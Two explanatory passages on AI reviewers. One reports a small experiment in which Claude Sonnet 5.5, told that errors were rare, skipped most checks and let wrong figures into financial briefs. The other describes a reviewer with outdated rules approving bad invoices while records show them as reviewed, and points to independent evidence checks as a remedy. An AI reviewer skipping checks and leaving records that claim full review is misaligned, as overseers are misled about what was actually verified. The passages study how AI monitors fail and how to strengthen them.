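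An AI reviewer can also skip checks when it is told that errors are rare. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs in which 30 percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. This was a small experiment with one model, and its instructions put a price on each check, so skipping checks was a reasonable response to false information. A company can easily mislead a reviewer in this way by accident, for example by giving it an accuracy figure from before a policy change.

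After the change in travel rules, an AI reviewer given the agent's outdated instructions would approve the 300 extra errors, and the company would lose the full $45,000 a month while its records listed every invoice as reviewed. A model from another AI company would do no better with the same instructions. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues for adding a check that uses a different source of evidence instead of another language model, and *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking approvals against sources when the models are likely to share a mistake. For invoices, that evidence could be the supplier's own statement, the contract or the current travel policy. Software can make many of these comparisons cheaply, but somebody has to give it the new policy.
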